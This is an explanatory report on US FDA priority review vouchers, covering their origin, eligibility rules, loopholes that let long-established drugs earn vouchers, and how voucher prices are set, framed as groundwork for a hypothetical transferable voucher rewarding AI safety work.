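# Transferable priority review vouchers as a way to reward AI safety work

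## What a priority review voucher is and why Congress created it

A priority review voucher is a transferable right to a faster decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs for sale in the United States. A company earns one by winning approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease, a rare childhood disease, or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. It can use the voucher to speed up the review of another of its drugs, or sell the voucher to a company with a more lucrative drug to submit. Congress created the first voucher program in 2007 and has added two more. One voucher sold for $200 million in January 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

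Congress created the voucher programs because companies expect to lose money developing drugs for some diseases. *Drug Development* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, cites a drug industry estimate that a sponsor (the company or organization responsible for a new drug) spends more than a decade and an average of $2.6 billion developing it. *The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulatory response* (Mukherjee, 2023) describes how, before starting, a company compares that cost with the revenue it expects worldwide over the drug's lifetime. For a disease that mainly affects very poor people, the expected revenue is less than the cost.

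*Developing Drugs For Developing Countries* (Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, 2006) gave Congress the idea for the voucher. It reports that infectious and parasitic diseases accounted for more than half of the healthy years of life lost in Africa in 2002, against 3 percent in developed countries. Low-income countries spent about $23 per person on health in 2001. Companies invested in HIV drugs because rich countries also had HIV patients, but more than 99 percent of the burden of malaria fell on developing countries. For many of these diseases, a lack of scientific knowledge was not the main obstacle. Researchers understood the parasites that cause leishmaniasis and sleeping sickness better than any others, yet promising compounds often never entered costly clinical trials.

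Drugs for rare childhood diseases and security threats also have small markets, and GAO adds that they are hard to test. Sponsors struggle to find enough patients with a rare childhood disease for a trial, and they cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or nerve gas.

### Paying for research and paying for results

Governments and charities can fill such a gap with push or pull incentives. Push incentives, such as grants and tax credits, pay for research in advance, while pull incentives, such as prizes, purchase guarantees and vouchers, pay for results. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which covers rare diseases, combines the two. A sponsor can claim a tax credit for part of its clinical testing costs, and gets seven years of exclusive sales if the drug succeeds. The credit covered up to half of those costs in 2006, but Congress cut it to a quarter from 2018.

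Push funding reduces the developer's risk and gives the funder some control over the project. But as Ridley and colleagues pointed out, the developer knows more than the funder about which projects are promising and which costs are reasonable. A pull incentive avoids that problem because nobody pays until a treatment reaches the market, but somebody must then provide the money. One working group estimated that donors would have to guarantee a market worth about $3 billion to get companies started on a vaccine for malaria, tuberculosis or AIDS.

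A priority review voucher is a pull incentive whose reward is a faster FDA review. The FDA aims to finish a standard review within 10 months and a priority review within 6. Ordinarily, a drug gets priority review if it treats a serious condition and would be a significant improvement on existing drugs. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA tells the sponsor which timetable applies. The agency concentrates staff and attention on priority applications, but the scientific standard for approval and the quality of evidence required are the same on both timetables.

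### The 2006 proposal

Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, all then at Duke University, noticed that of 29 drugs launched in the 1990s that reached $1 billion in sales by their fifth year, only 14 had received priority review from the FDA. The cholesterol drug Zocor and the blood pressure drug Norvasc had both received standard reviews. At the time a standard review took 18.4 months on average and a priority review 6.4, so the makers of such drugs were losing about a year of sales and would have paid for a faster review.

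"Developing Drugs for Developing Countries," a 2006 paper in Health Affairs, proposed rewarding the developer of a treatment for a neglected disease with a transferable voucher. To qualify, the treatment would have to win approval from the FDA or its European counterpart and be clinically superior to existing treatments. The developer would also have to give up the patent rights and find at least one manufacturer. The voucher would entitle its holder to priority review of a different drug, so the developer could sell it to a company that wanted a faster review.

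"Developing Drugs for Developing Countries," the 2006 paper that proposed the voucher, estimated that one would sell for more than a developer would spend on clinical trials after tax credits. It considered a drug in the top tenth by sales, with a net present value (what all its future profits are worth today) of $2.92 billion, and discounted future income at 11 percent a year. Receiving that income a year earlier would be worth roughly 11 percent of the total, which the paper put at $322 million. It expected the faster review to cost the FDA about $1 million more than a standard one and proposed charging the voucher holder a fee to cover this, so a buyer should have been willing to pay up to $321 million. It put average clinical trial costs at $504 million, half of which the orphan drug tax credit would cover. The remaining $252 million was less than the expected price of a voucher. If one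 voucher turned out to be too little, the government could award two.

Patients taking the profitable drug would also gain, because they would get it a year sooner. The paper valued that benefit at about $161 million. The gain from the drug for a neglected disease could be far larger. At a conventional $100 per healthy year saved, a product that removed 22 percent of the burden of malaria for one year would be worth $1 billion.

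The obvious alternative was a transferable patent extension, which would let a company earn extra months of monopoly on one drug by developing another. Ridley and colleagues conceded that a cautious company might prefer it, since the value of a drug already on the market is easier to predict. But a patent extension delays cheap generic copies, so the patients who take the extended drug, and their insurers, end up funding the research. Ridley and colleagues assumed that under faster review the patent period would shift forward with the launch, so generics would arrive sooner too. They also considered a more direct scheme, in which the government would auction the right to priority review and give the proceeds to the developer. They preferred to link the two drugs, partly because each half of the bargain would appeal to a different political constituency.

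*The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher* (Berman and Radhakrishna, 2017) still put the cost to taxpayers at "essentially nothing", since the user fee pays for the extra review work. That may be true of the voucher alone, but the 2006 calculation also relied on the tax credit, which is about $252 million of public money for an average drug.

The proposal became law unusually fast. According to a Duke University site that Ridley maintains, the authors presented the paper at the National Press Club in March 2006, and a reporter there told them that Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas would be interested. The university's announcement that month quoted Moe as saying that people who had benefited from innovation "shouldn't accept 'market failure' as insurmountable" (Duke Today, 2006). Brownback, a Republican, drafted an amendment, and Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, joined as a sponsor. Congress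 passed it in 2007 as part of a larger FDA law.

Congress left out the original proposal's requirements that a company surrender its patents and find a manufacturer. Neither appears among the conditions that the FDA lists in *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*, so a company can collect a voucher without ensuring that patients in poor countries get the drug. The reward also shrank, because the FDA's goal for priority review is four months shorter than its goal for standard review, while the 2006 estimate assumed a gap of twelve months.

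### One voucher from approval to redemption

The first voucher known to have been sold belonged to BioMarin, a biotechnology company, and its history includes every stage of the process.

A sponsor requests a voucher in its drug application and supplies evidence that the drug meets the program's rules, including that it qualifies for priority review on its own merits. Two drugs therefore get faster review for each voucher, the one that earns it and the one that later uses it. In 2014 the FDA approved BioMarin's treatment for a rare childhood disease.

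BioMarin received the voucher with the approval, since the FDA announces its voucher decision in the approval letter. The company received no cash. The agency has little discretion over the award. Under the U.S. Code's section on security threats, the government "shall award" a voucher when it approves a qualifying drug.

The drug company Regeneron bought the voucher that year for $67.5 million. Holders may resell a voucher any number of times, and nobody has to tell the FDA the price. Each new owner of a pediatric voucher must notify the agency within 30 days, but the FDA may not learn that a voucher of the other two kinds was sold until the buyer uses it. GAO found that FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019 and that holders had sold at least 17.

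A voucher holder must notify the FDA at least 90 days before submitting the drug application, and the notice is a binding commitment to pay the extra user fee. The notice period affects what a voucher is worth. The tropical program originally required 365 days' notice, which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, called a major problem because companies often apply almost immediately after a drug clears its late-stage trials. When RAPS wrote, no tropical voucher had been sold in seven years, while a pediatric voucher had been sold within two. The notice rule probably explains only part of that difference, since only three tropical vouchers existed by then and two of the holders later used their own.

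A voucher can be used only once, and the holder must pay a fee to redeem it. In fiscal year 2025 the fee was $2,482,446, on top of the ordinary charge for a drug application. Regeneron and its partner Sanofi used a voucher for a new cholesterol drug and reached the market ahead of a similar drug from Amgen. A voucher speeds up the FDA's decision but does not guarantee approval. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug and redeemed it in 2011 for a gout treatment, but the FDA declined to approve the application.

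### The three programs and their end dates

Congress extended the idea to rare pediatric diseases in 2012 and, in 2016, to medical countermeasures, meaning drugs and vaccines against security threats.

| Program | Created | What qualifies | Vouchers awarded | New awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical disease | 2007 | A drug or vaccine for a listed disease, such as malaria, tuberculosis or Chagas disease | 15 (December 2025) | No end date |
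| Rare pediatric disease | 2012 | A drug for a serious disease that mainly affects people from birth to 18 and, in most cases, fewer than 200,000 people in the US | About 73 (April 2026) | Until 30 September 2029 |
| Medical countermeasure | 2016 | A drug or vaccine against an official "material threat", such as smallpox, anthrax or nerve agents | 9 | Ended 1 October 2023 |

The pediatric figure has to be pieced together from more than one source. Priority Review Voucher Watch, which tracks company filings and FDA notices, counted 106 vouchers by 18 December 2025. That total appears to include 16 from the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, a separate FDA pilot that promises reviews in one to two months and does not allow sales. Subtracting those and the tropical disease and countermeasure vouchers leaves 66. Serebrov (2026), in *Pediatric PRVs top the voucher popularity contest*,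 reported seven more by 9 April 2026. The Commissioner's pilot shares little with the three programs beyond its name, and it may already be over. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, noted that the FDA had awarded none of the pilot's vouchers since its commissioner left in May, although the health department maintains that the pilot continues.

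Only the tropical program is permanent. FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment (Again?)* (2025) notes that Congress would have to pass a new law to end it, whereas the other two lapse if Congress does nothing. The pediatric program has been close to expiring for most of its existence. The 2012 law set it to close a year after the third award. By the fall of 2024, Congress had moved the end date seven times, including three times between October and December 2020, according to *History*, a chronology of the voucher laws.

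The eighth attempt failed in December 2024. A spending bill introduced on 17 December would have extended the pediatric program to 2029 and revived the countermeasure program until the end of 2026. Congress dropped both provisions when it shortened the bill to avoid a government shutdown, and the pediatric program lapsed on 20 December. The FDA could still award vouchers for drugs it had formally designated as pediatric treatments before that date, if it approved the drugs by 30 September 2026. Awards therefore continued, with six in 2025 compared with nine in 2024.

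The Consolidated Appropriations Act, signed on 3 February 2026, restored the program. The FDA says in *Rare Pediatric Disease Designation and Priority Review Voucher Programs* that it may award vouchers until 30 September 2029, with no separate deadline for designation. Congress also ordered GAO to study whether the program works and gave it five years to report, according to Spencer Fane's *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029*. The report could arrive as late as February 2031, sixteen months after the program is due to end.

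The countermeasure program remains closed. The FDA's *21st Century Cures Act* lists nine recipients, including the makers of two COVID-19 vaccines, which had plenty of buyers. The vouchers don't expire, so holders can still use or sell any that remain. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) describes a House bill of 24 November 2026 that would renew the wider preparedness law, whose core powers also expired in 2023. Unless Congress revives the vouchers as well, the total will stay at nine.

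The program's future matters to a company deciding whether to begin a project that may take ten years. Berman and Radhakrishna wrote that investors hold back partly because Congress might end the program or change its rules, and partly because they doubt the future price of vouchers.

A hypothetical AI safety voucher would be a tradable regulatory privilege that a government awards for a verified contribution to AI safety. The drug voucher depends on three conditions. The FDA controls a wait that companies will pay to shorten, its approval of the first drug proves that the sponsor has delivered something, and it can speed up the second drug's review without asking for less evidence. Which of these conditions made the scheme work or fail, and would they also hold for AI?

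## How a voucher is earned and how the rules were exploited

When the FDA approves a drug, it has good evidence that the drug works, but much weaker evidence that the company receiving the voucher developed it, or that anyone developed it recently. The rules Congress wrote in 2007 did not require companies to show either. Between 2009 and 2020, companies earned five vouchers for medicines that doctors in affected countries had been prescribing for about a decade or longer, in two cases for nearly half a century.

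### The tests for a tropical disease voucher

A drug must first prevent or treat a listed disease. The U.S. Code's *Priority review to encourage treatments for tropical diseases* lists 18, including malaria, tuberculosis, cholera and leprosy. Congress listed 16 of them in 2007, then added Ebola and related viruses in 2014 and Zika in 2016. The FDA can add any other infectious disease that has no significant market in rich countries and mostly affects poor and marginalized people. Anyone may nominate a disease through a public docket. The FDA has added nine this way, including Chagas disease in 2015 and rabies and chikungunya in 2018, and has turned down three. Mukherjee points out that eight of the diseases, among them malaria and tuberculosis, fall outside the World Health Organization's (WHO) definition of a neglected tropical disease.

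A drug for a listed disease qualifies for a voucher regardless of who its customers are. In 2016, the FDA approved Vaxchora, PaxVax's cholera vaccine for travelers, and PaxVax sold the resulting voucher to Gilead for $290 million.

The drug must also contain no active moiety (the part of a molecule that produces its effect) that the FDA has approved in an earlier application. Companies exploited this rule because it treats a drug as new if it is new to the FDA. GAO confirmed that the FDA does not evaluate whether an ingredient is already in use outside the United States. Use in animals doesn't count against a drug either. Vets already used moxidectin widely when it earned a voucher in 2018 as a treatment for people, according to Pink Sheet's *Moxidectin Sponsors Credit PRV Program For Enabling River Blindness Approval*.

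Since only the first approval of an ingredient counts, two companies with the same drug can race each other for the voucher. Citeline's *GSK Wins First-Ever Voucher Race With Anti-Malarial Approval* describes how GlaxoSmithKline beat a smaller company, 60 Degrees, to approval of the malaria drug tafenoquine in July 2018 and took the voucher. But two different products for the same disease can each earn one. Valneva received a voucher in 2023 for the first chikungunya vaccine. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic catches up to rival Valneva with broad chikungunya vaccine approval* reports that Bavarian Nordic received another in 2025 for a rival vaccine.

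The FDA can easily check whether it has approved a drug before, because it only has to consult its own records. A government that wanted to reward AI safety techniques would have no register of approved techniques to check claims against.

Finally, the application must itself qualify for priority review, which means the drug must improve significantly on existing treatments. The FDA compares it only with treatments available in the United States, so a drug that is decades old elsewhere can pass easily if no American company has registered a treatment for the disease. Old drugs have met this condition and earned vouchers.

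Until 2017 a sponsor had to meet few other requirements. It had to submit its application after the law took effect on September 27, 2007, but it did not need to have run a clinical trial.

### Five old drugs

Novartis earned the first voucher for Coartem, a malaria drug that combines artemether and lumefantrine. The drug was first registered in 1999 (Brennan, 2019, *Tropical Disease PRV Fix Didn't Stop Novartis From Winning Another*). In 2002 the WHO put it on its Essential Medicines List, a register of the medicines every health system should have. So the first voucher rewarded work that Novartis had finished years before Congress created the program.

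| Drug | Disease | In use or approved in an affected country | FDA approval | Voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artemether-lumefantrine (Coartem) | Malaria | By about 1999 | April 2009 | Novartis used it |
| Miltefosine (Impavido) | Leishmaniasis | 2002 | March 2014 | Knight sold it for $125 million |
| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 1971 | August 2017 | Chemo Research sold it; price undisclosed |
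| Triclabendazole (Egaten) | Fascioliasis, a liver fluke infection | 1986 | February 2019 | Novartis used it |
| Nifurtimox (Lampit) | Chagas disease | About 1970 | August 2020 | Bayer sold it for $98 million |

Critics most often cite the case of miltefosine. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) traces its history. Two research groups independently discovered it as a possible cancer drug in the early 1980s, and Germany approved it in 1993 for skin tumors that had spread from breast cancer. In 1995 a WHO research program joined with the German company Asta Medica to develop it against visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. Trials began in 1996, and India approved the drug in 2002. The Canadian company Paladin Labs bought the rights in 2008 for $8.5 million.

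The FDA approved miltefosine on March 19, 2014, based on existing studies. By then Paladin's chief executive had sold the company and founded another, Knight Therapeutics, which took over the voucher. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead that November for $125 million, nearly fifteen times what Paladin had paid for the drug.

Two nonprofits, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and Doctors Without Borders, objected that Paladin had invested very little in research that public and private funders had largely paid for in the 1990s. They asked Knight to disclose the drug's production cost and sell it at that price. Knight had no legal duty to do either. Gosnell, Hu and colleagues (2023) interviewed Ridley for *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities. He repeatedly gave miltefosine as an example of a wasted voucher and could think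 of no other case in which most of the value had gone to the company instead of patients.

Benznidazole shows how a change to the disease list can make an old drug valuable. Researchers described its effect on the Chagas parasite in 1967, Roche launched it in 1971, and the WHO listed it as essential in 1987. It could not earn a voucher for the first eight years of the program because Chagas disease was not on the American list. The FDA added the disease in August 2015, and several companies then raced to register the drug. One was KaloBios, a failing biotech firm whose chief executive, Martin Shkreli, had invested nothing in developing the drug and planned to buy the rights to it.

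In the end the voucher went to Chemo Research, which was working with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative and an Argentine foundation, Mundo Sano. The partners had agreed to spend a substantial part of the proceeds on Chagas patients and other health work. The public got something from this voucher that it didn't get from miltefosine, but only because Chemo Research beat KaloBios to approval. Under the FDA's rules, KaloBios would have received the same reward if it had been first.

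Triclabendazole and nifurtimox had similarly long histories. Doctors were treating people with triclabendazole by 1986, and Bayer's nifurtimox had been on the market since about 1970. None of the companies that earned these five vouchers broke a rule, because Congress had offered the reward for FDA approval and they obtained it.

### All fourteen awards

Goh and colleagues reviewed all 14 vouchers that the FDA awarded under the tropical program between 2007 and 2024, which helps show how typical these cases are. For each product, they looked up when the FDA approved it, when a country where the disease is endemic first approved or used it, and when the WHO endorsed it. They also classified the recipients by size and traced what happened to the vouchers.

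Seven of the 14 products had reached at least one affected country before the FDA approved them. The other seven had no clear record of earlier approval or use in an affected country. They include two important tuberculosis drugs, bedaquiline and pretomanid, along with moxidectin, tafenoquine and three vaccines. Some of these were still not entirely new. Vaxchora, for example, is a reformulation of a cholera vaccine sold in Europe in the 1990s until its maker withdrew it for lack of demand.

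Goh and colleagues give two different medians for the delay between a drug's use abroad and its FDA approval, without explaining the difference. The abstract gives 8.7 years, measured from the first "regulatory approval or use" in an endemic country. The results section gives 9.7 years and mentions only regulatory approval. Counting use as well as approval can only make a drug's starting date earlier, so for the same set of products the abstract's figure should be the larger one, and the difference in wording doesn't explain the gap.

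Neither number can be the median for all 14 products. If seven of them reached the United States first, and so had no delay, the median for the whole group is half the shortest delay among the other seven. Sanofi's dengue vaccine was first approved in 2015 and won FDA approval in 2019, so that shortest delay was at most about four years, and the median at most about two. The nine or ten years is better read as the typical delay for products that reached other countries first.

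This also affects how much weight to put on the paper's conclusion that the program has "primarily rewarded regulatory filings for long-established therapies". By the paper's own figures, five of the 14 products had been in use for more than a decade. Rewarding them is a serious flaw in a program meant to pay for new treatments, but they account for a little over a third of the awards.

The finding that most vouchers went to large companies is harder to dispute. Nine of the 14 went to companies that had at least 1,000 employees or a large partner. Four of those nine involved smaller firms or nonprofits as partners. The sponsors usually had not discovered the drugs themselves.

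In *The priority review voucher*, Olliaro and Torreele (2024) judged the same 14 awards by what patients gained. They found no innovation in four: Coartem, miltefosine, triclabendazole and nifurtimox. They also considered Vaxchora of no use in countries where cholera is endemic. But they called the children's version of benznidazole "a welcome improvement", and they credited moxidectin, the sleeping sickness drug fexinidazole and the two tuberculosis drugs with real medical benefit. By their count, about a third of the vouchers went to products that offered nothing new, which is close to the share in Goh's list, though the two lists differ.

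Olliaro and Torreele were responding to *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development* (Ridley, Lasanta and Storer Jones, 2024), which called for the European Union to adopt a voucher for "novel" products. Besides objecting to vouchers for old drugs, they argued that a voucher rewards marketing authorization whether or not patients can get or afford the product, and that even the valuable tuberculosis drugs went on sale at prices that campaigners spent years fighting. A voucher is worth more if the drug that uses it will sell at a high price, so they thought a government that relies on vouchers condones high prices. They also saw no public health reason to speed up the review of a drug if the FDA does not think it deserves a faster review on medical grounds.

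A stricter novelty rule, like the one in the European proposal, would address the complaint about old drugs but not the others. Olliaro and Torreele accepted that conditions on need, benefit, price and availability could make the incentive worthwhile, but thought the result would be a very different scheme.

### The 2017 repair

By January 2017 the program's inventor, Ridley, was arguing in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017) that experience had exposed weaknesses Congress needed to fix. That August, in a law renewing the FDA's user fees, Congress added two conditions for tropical disease vouchers. The conditions apply to applications submitted after September 30, 2017.

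The application must now contain at least one new clinical study that is essential to the approval and that the sponsor ran or paid for. A bioavailability study, which only measures how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, is not enough. The sponsor must also attest that nobody submitted reports of the qualifying studies before September 27, 2007, the day the voucher program became law, in an application to regulators in India, Brazil, Thailand or any member of an international scheme for inspecting drug factories. A study that reached a regulator before then cannot have been a response to the voucher.

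The new-study condition would probably have stopped the miltefosine award, since that application relied on earlier trials that others had run. The attestation would have ruled out any trial Novartis had used to register Coartem in those countries before 2007. But both conditions restrict the studies and not the drug, so a company can still take a medicine that has been sold abroad for forty years, run one new trial that the FDA considers essential, and earn a voucher. It can also earn one with a study it first submitted to a foreign regulator in, say, 2012.

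Novartis received its second voucher, for triclabendazole, without needing any of these loopholes. The FDA awarded it in February 2019, well after the new rule took effect, even though the drug had been registered in Egypt in 1998 and in France by 2002. Brennan asked the FDA why, and the agency replied that the new conditions did not apply to this application. The approval letter dates the first portion of the application to September 21, 2017, nine days before the deadline, and the application itself to June 14, 2018.

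Novartis did contribute work of its own. It told Brennan that it had run several clinical investigations of triclabendazole and submitted data from more than 20 studies. It also donates the drug through the WHO and expected to reach 300,000 patients a year. But the studies behind the French registration could not have counted under the new rule, and Novartis never had to show that it had newer ones.

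Nifurtimox is the more useful test of the revised rule. The FDA approved it for children in August 2020, nearly three years after the revision, so Bayer presumably met the new conditions with a recent trial. If so, the rule worked as Congress intended, yet a drug from about 1970 still earned a voucher. The public did get a new study of how to treat children, but it is unclear whether one study is worth the price of a voucher.

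Gosnell and colleagues think the problem is mostly over, because companies have probably run out of suitable drugs. The tropical program's awards since nifurtimox fit that view. They went to fexinidazole and two chikungunya vaccines, none of which had been in use for decades. Opportunities have shrunk partly because an ingredient can be registered with the FDA for the first time only once. But the supply also depends on the disease list, which the FDA can extend. A single order made benznidazole eligible 44 years after its launch. The agency last added diseases in 2020, and any future addition could make another old drug valuable, although its sponsor would now have to run a trial.

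### How the pediatric rules differ

Most vouchers come from the rare pediatric disease program. The pediatric section of the U.S. Code requires that the disease be rare and that its serious or life-threatening effects "primarily affect" people from birth to 18. Until 2016 the law required the disease itself to affect mainly children. Now a disease that many adults live with can qualify if its worst effects appear mostly in childhood.

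The sponsor must rely on data from children and on doses intended for them, and may not ask for approval in adults in the same application. These conditions provide some of the protection that the tropical program lacked until 2017, because a company can't earn a voucher with adult trials alone. But the novelty test again depends on what the FDA has approved before. The section doesn't require an attestation about studies filed abroad, so a sponsor could bring in a children's drug with a long foreign history.

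A company can also find out early whether its drug is likely to qualify by asking the FDA, during development, to designate it as a treatment for a rare pediatric disease. The agency must answer within 60 days. Most drugs in the tropical disease program don't need this step because the sponsor can check the list of eligible diseases. The law has never generally required a designation for a voucher, but whenever Congress let the pediatric program begin to lapse, only drugs with a designation could still qualify. FDA Law Blog's *Rare Disease Month Developments* (2026) notes that the agency kept granting designations during the most recent lapse, even though a new one could not lead to a voucher.

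The pediatric and tropical programs differ most in what happens after the award. The FDA may revoke a pediatric voucher if the company does not start selling the drug in the United States within 365 days of approval. The company must also report, within five years, how many Americans have the disease, how much of the drug they were likely to need, and how much it distributed. The tropical program has neither provision. Revocation is discretionary and does not depend on price, so a company can keep its voucher however much it charges. Adding the sales requirement to the tropical program would achieve little, because it covers only US sales and the patients who most need those drugs live elsewhere.

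The countermeasure program, now closed to new awards, had a list of eligible threats that depended on judgments by the Department of Homeland Security. GAO found that the department could identify a new threat without announcing it, so a company could have been working on an eligible drug without knowing it.

### The case for rewarding US registration

Some people defend the awards for old drugs by arguing that registering a medicine in the United States is useful in itself. An application gets scattered trial results reviewed by a demanding regulator, and approval lets American doctors prescribe the drug in the ordinary way. About 300,000 people in the United States have Chagas disease, and before 2017 they had no approved treatment. But the gain so far has been small. After approval, the average number of people obtaining benznidazole rose from under five a month to 13.

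Registration might also help patients elsewhere if other authorities follow the FDA, but the evidence from Goh and colleagues is mixed. Many international buyers will only purchase medicines that have passed the WHO's quality check, called prequalification. Eight of the 14 products have passed, five of them after FDA approval, which is consistent with approval helping. The old drugs provide almost no support for this. Coartem passed five years before the FDA approved it, and benznidazole, triclabendazole and nifurtimox still have not passed. Products were also usually added to the Essential Medicines List before FDA approval, by a median of 5.2 years.

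Some of the people GAO interviewed wanted vouchers only for drugs that are new to the world. The better argument against this came from a drug company, which said that if a drug had to win approval in the United States first, companies would hold it back from the countries that need it most. This is a real danger, because a company with a new malaria drug and a $100 million voucher at stake would have good reason to delay its application in Africa. Congress could avoid this by allowing a sponsor several years between a drug's first approval anywhere and its FDA application. That limit would still rule out products with long histories of use abroad, which Goh and colleagues suggest excluding.

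Other people told GAO that existing drugs can bring significant benefits in new combinations or against other diseases. Moxidectin is one such drug. It was well established in animals, but turning it into a treatment for river blindness took new formulations, doses and trials. Gosnell and colleagues report that its nonprofit sponsor raised $13 million from an investment fund based on the expected voucher. A rule that excluded every old molecule would have excluded this project, so eligibility should depend on how much new work the sponsor did.

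A sponsor either earns a voucher or does not, so the FDA's rules can't reward a new product more than an old one. According to FDA Law Blog, Bayer's voucher for nifurtimox, a drug launched half a century earlier, sold for $98 million, and Valneva's voucher for the world's first chikungunya vaccine sold for $103 million.

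## What a voucher is worth and how its price is set

Bayer and Valneva received almost the same price because a buyer gains nothing from the drug that earned a voucher. The buyer is paying for about four months of earlier sales of its own drug. The price it will pay depends on that drug's expected profits, when its monopoly ends and whether a competitor is close behind. The market price also depends on how many other companies want a voucher and how many vouchers are for sale.

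### The value of four months

Ridley's site at Duke University lists three ways a voucher can affect a drug's commercial value. The time-value effect comes from receiving the same profits sooner, the exclusivity effect from selling the drug for longer before its patent expires, and the competitive effect from launching earlier relative to rivals. A short formula covers the first two.

Suppose a drug's future profits, discounted at r a year, are worth V on the day it launches. If the drug launches D years earlier, the profits also arrive D years sooner, and this time-value effect makes them worth about D × rV more.

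If the patent expires on a fixed date, the company also gets to sell the drug for D years longer. New drugs sell slowly at first, so the extra months might seem to be worth little. But the slow start happens either way, only earlier, and the extra months effectively come at the end, when profits are highest. If the drug earns P in the last year before the patent expires, T years after launch, the extra time brings in D × P. Discounting that sum back to launch means multiplying it by e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The two effects together are:

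Gain ≈ D × (rV + P × e^(−rT))

Suppose a drug's profit rises evenly to $1 billion a year over five years and stays there until the patent expires in year 12. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the five years of growth are worth just over $1.80 billion at launch and the seven years at the peak just over $3.05 billion, so V is about $4.86 billion and rV about $486 million. The $1 billion profit in year 12 is worth about $301 million at launch. Since a voucher saves about a third of a year, the gain is a third of the sum of rV and that $301 million, or about $262 million. The time-value effect accounts for $162 million of this and the exclusivity effect for $100 million. An exact calculation gives $267 million, so the shortcut is close.

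A faster review adds exclusivity only if the patent's expiry date is fixed. PwC's *Priority review vouchers*, a consultancy briefing from the program's early years, noted that a voucher can help a company regain patent protection it would otherwise lose during review. But some drugs rely on protection that runs from approval, such as the seven years for rare diseases, so launching them earlier also ends their protection earlier. The gain in the example is then only $162 million. US law also extends some patents, up to a limit, to make up for time lost in review. Where the extension covers the whole review, a faster review adds no patent time.

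The 2006 proposal counted only the time-value effect because it assumed the patent period would move with the launch. It estimated that a full year's head start was worth $322 million. The same calculation gives about $107 million for four months, close to what vouchers sold for in 2018 and 2019.

Voucher prices have since risen to about $200 million. At that price, a company whose drug follows the pattern in the example would break even if the drug's annual profit peaked at about $760 million when the patent expires on a fixed date, or at about $1.2 billion when exclusivity runs from approval. Only a company that expects a very successful drug should be interested in buying a voucher.

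### What a buyer deducts

The buyer gains only if the FDA approves the drug. If the buyer estimates an 85 percent chance of approval on the first attempt, the $262 million in the example falls to about $223 million, and the redemption fee takes off another $2.5 million. If the FDA rejects the drug, the voucher is still used up, as happened with Novartis's gout treatment.

A voucher is also worth nothing for a drug that would have received priority review anyway. A company can't be sure whether its drug would when it buys the voucher, because the FDA chooses the review timetable only after the application arrives. One company told GAO that it wanted the FDA to tell it earlier, so that it would not waste a voucher. If a buyer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its drug will qualify without a voucher, it should cut its offer by a quarter.

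Companies often buy a voucher well before they need it. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in August 2015 and redeemed it in December 2018 for Rinvoq, a rheumatoid arthritis drug. At 10 percent annual interest, the wait raised the effective cost to about $480 million. GAO found that a holder can still transfer a voucher after notifying the FDA, as long as it has not submitted the application. A buyer whose drug fails in a trial before then can resell the voucher and lose only the interest and any fall in price.

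### Beating a rival to market

A voucher can be worth more if it lets a drug launch before its competitors. *The Commercial Market For Priority Review Vouchers* (Ridley and Régnier, 2016) estimated that a third of a voucher's commercial value comes from taking market share from competitors, and the rest from earlier sales and longer exclusivity. If those are worth $220 million for a particular drug, a voucher would be worth about $330 million in total. The one-third share is an average, and a drug with no close competitor gains no market share this way.

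Regeneron and Sanofi bought the first voucher ever sold, BioMarin's, in July 2014, betting that it would help them compete with Amgen. They were developing alirocumab, which lowers cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9, and Amgen was developing evolocumab, which works the same way. Amgen submitted its application in August 2014. According to GAO, Regeneron and Sanofi used the voucher in November, so they were about three months behind.

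Sanofi and Regeneron paid $67.5 million for a voucher that shortened the FDA's review of alirocumab by four months. The FDA approved the drug on July 24, 2015, about five weeks before it approved Amgen's competing drug, evolocumab, on August 27. Without the voucher, alirocumab's approval would have come in late November, about three months after evolocumab's. It is hard to say how much the lead was worth, since evolocumab went on to outsell alirocumab.

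Other companies have bought vouchers for similar reasons. Three of the companies GAO contacted said they might redeem one to reach the market before a competitor. Companies had redeemed 16 vouchers by September 2019, five of them for HIV drugs. Gilead used three of those five, and its main rival in HIV, ViiV, used two. If two competitors both use a voucher, neither gains time on the other, so each may be paying partly to avoid falling behind.

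### Twelve years of prices

Because the FDA does not collect prices, GAO assembled its list from press releases and financial filings, and found a price for only 14 of the 17 sales it knew of. RAPS (2017) reported that companies had disclosed buyers, prices and intended uses in the early years but were by then disclosing less. Teva, for example, said it had paid $150 million for a voucher but did not name the seller. Large companies may not have to report a purchase that is small relative to their business. The buyers of several recent vouchers are still unknown.

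The table lists disclosed prices alongside the number of vouchers that the FDA awarded. The counts for 2024 to 2026 cover only pediatric vouchers.

| Year | Disclosed prices in $ million (seller) | Vouchers awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 (BioMarin), 125 (Knight) | 2 |
| 2015 | 245 (Retrophin), 350 (United Therapeutics) | 5 |
| 2016 | 290 (PaxVax) | 3 |
| 2017 | 125 (Sarepta), 130 (Marathon), 125 (BioMarin), 130 (Ultragenyx) | 6 |
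| 2018 | 110 (Spark), 80.6 (Ultragenyx), 80 (SIGA) | 8 |
| 2019 | 105 (GW Research), 95 (Sobi) | 5 by September |
| 2020–2023 | Usually about 100 | Not counted here |
| 2024 | 158 (a sale in August) | 9 |
| 2025 | 150 (Zevra), 160 (Bavarian Nordic), 200 (Jazz) | 6 |
| 2026 | 205 (Cyprium), 180 (Rocket), 195 (Denali), 203 (Ultragenyx), 190 (Egetis), 205 (Scholar Rock) | About 7 by early April |

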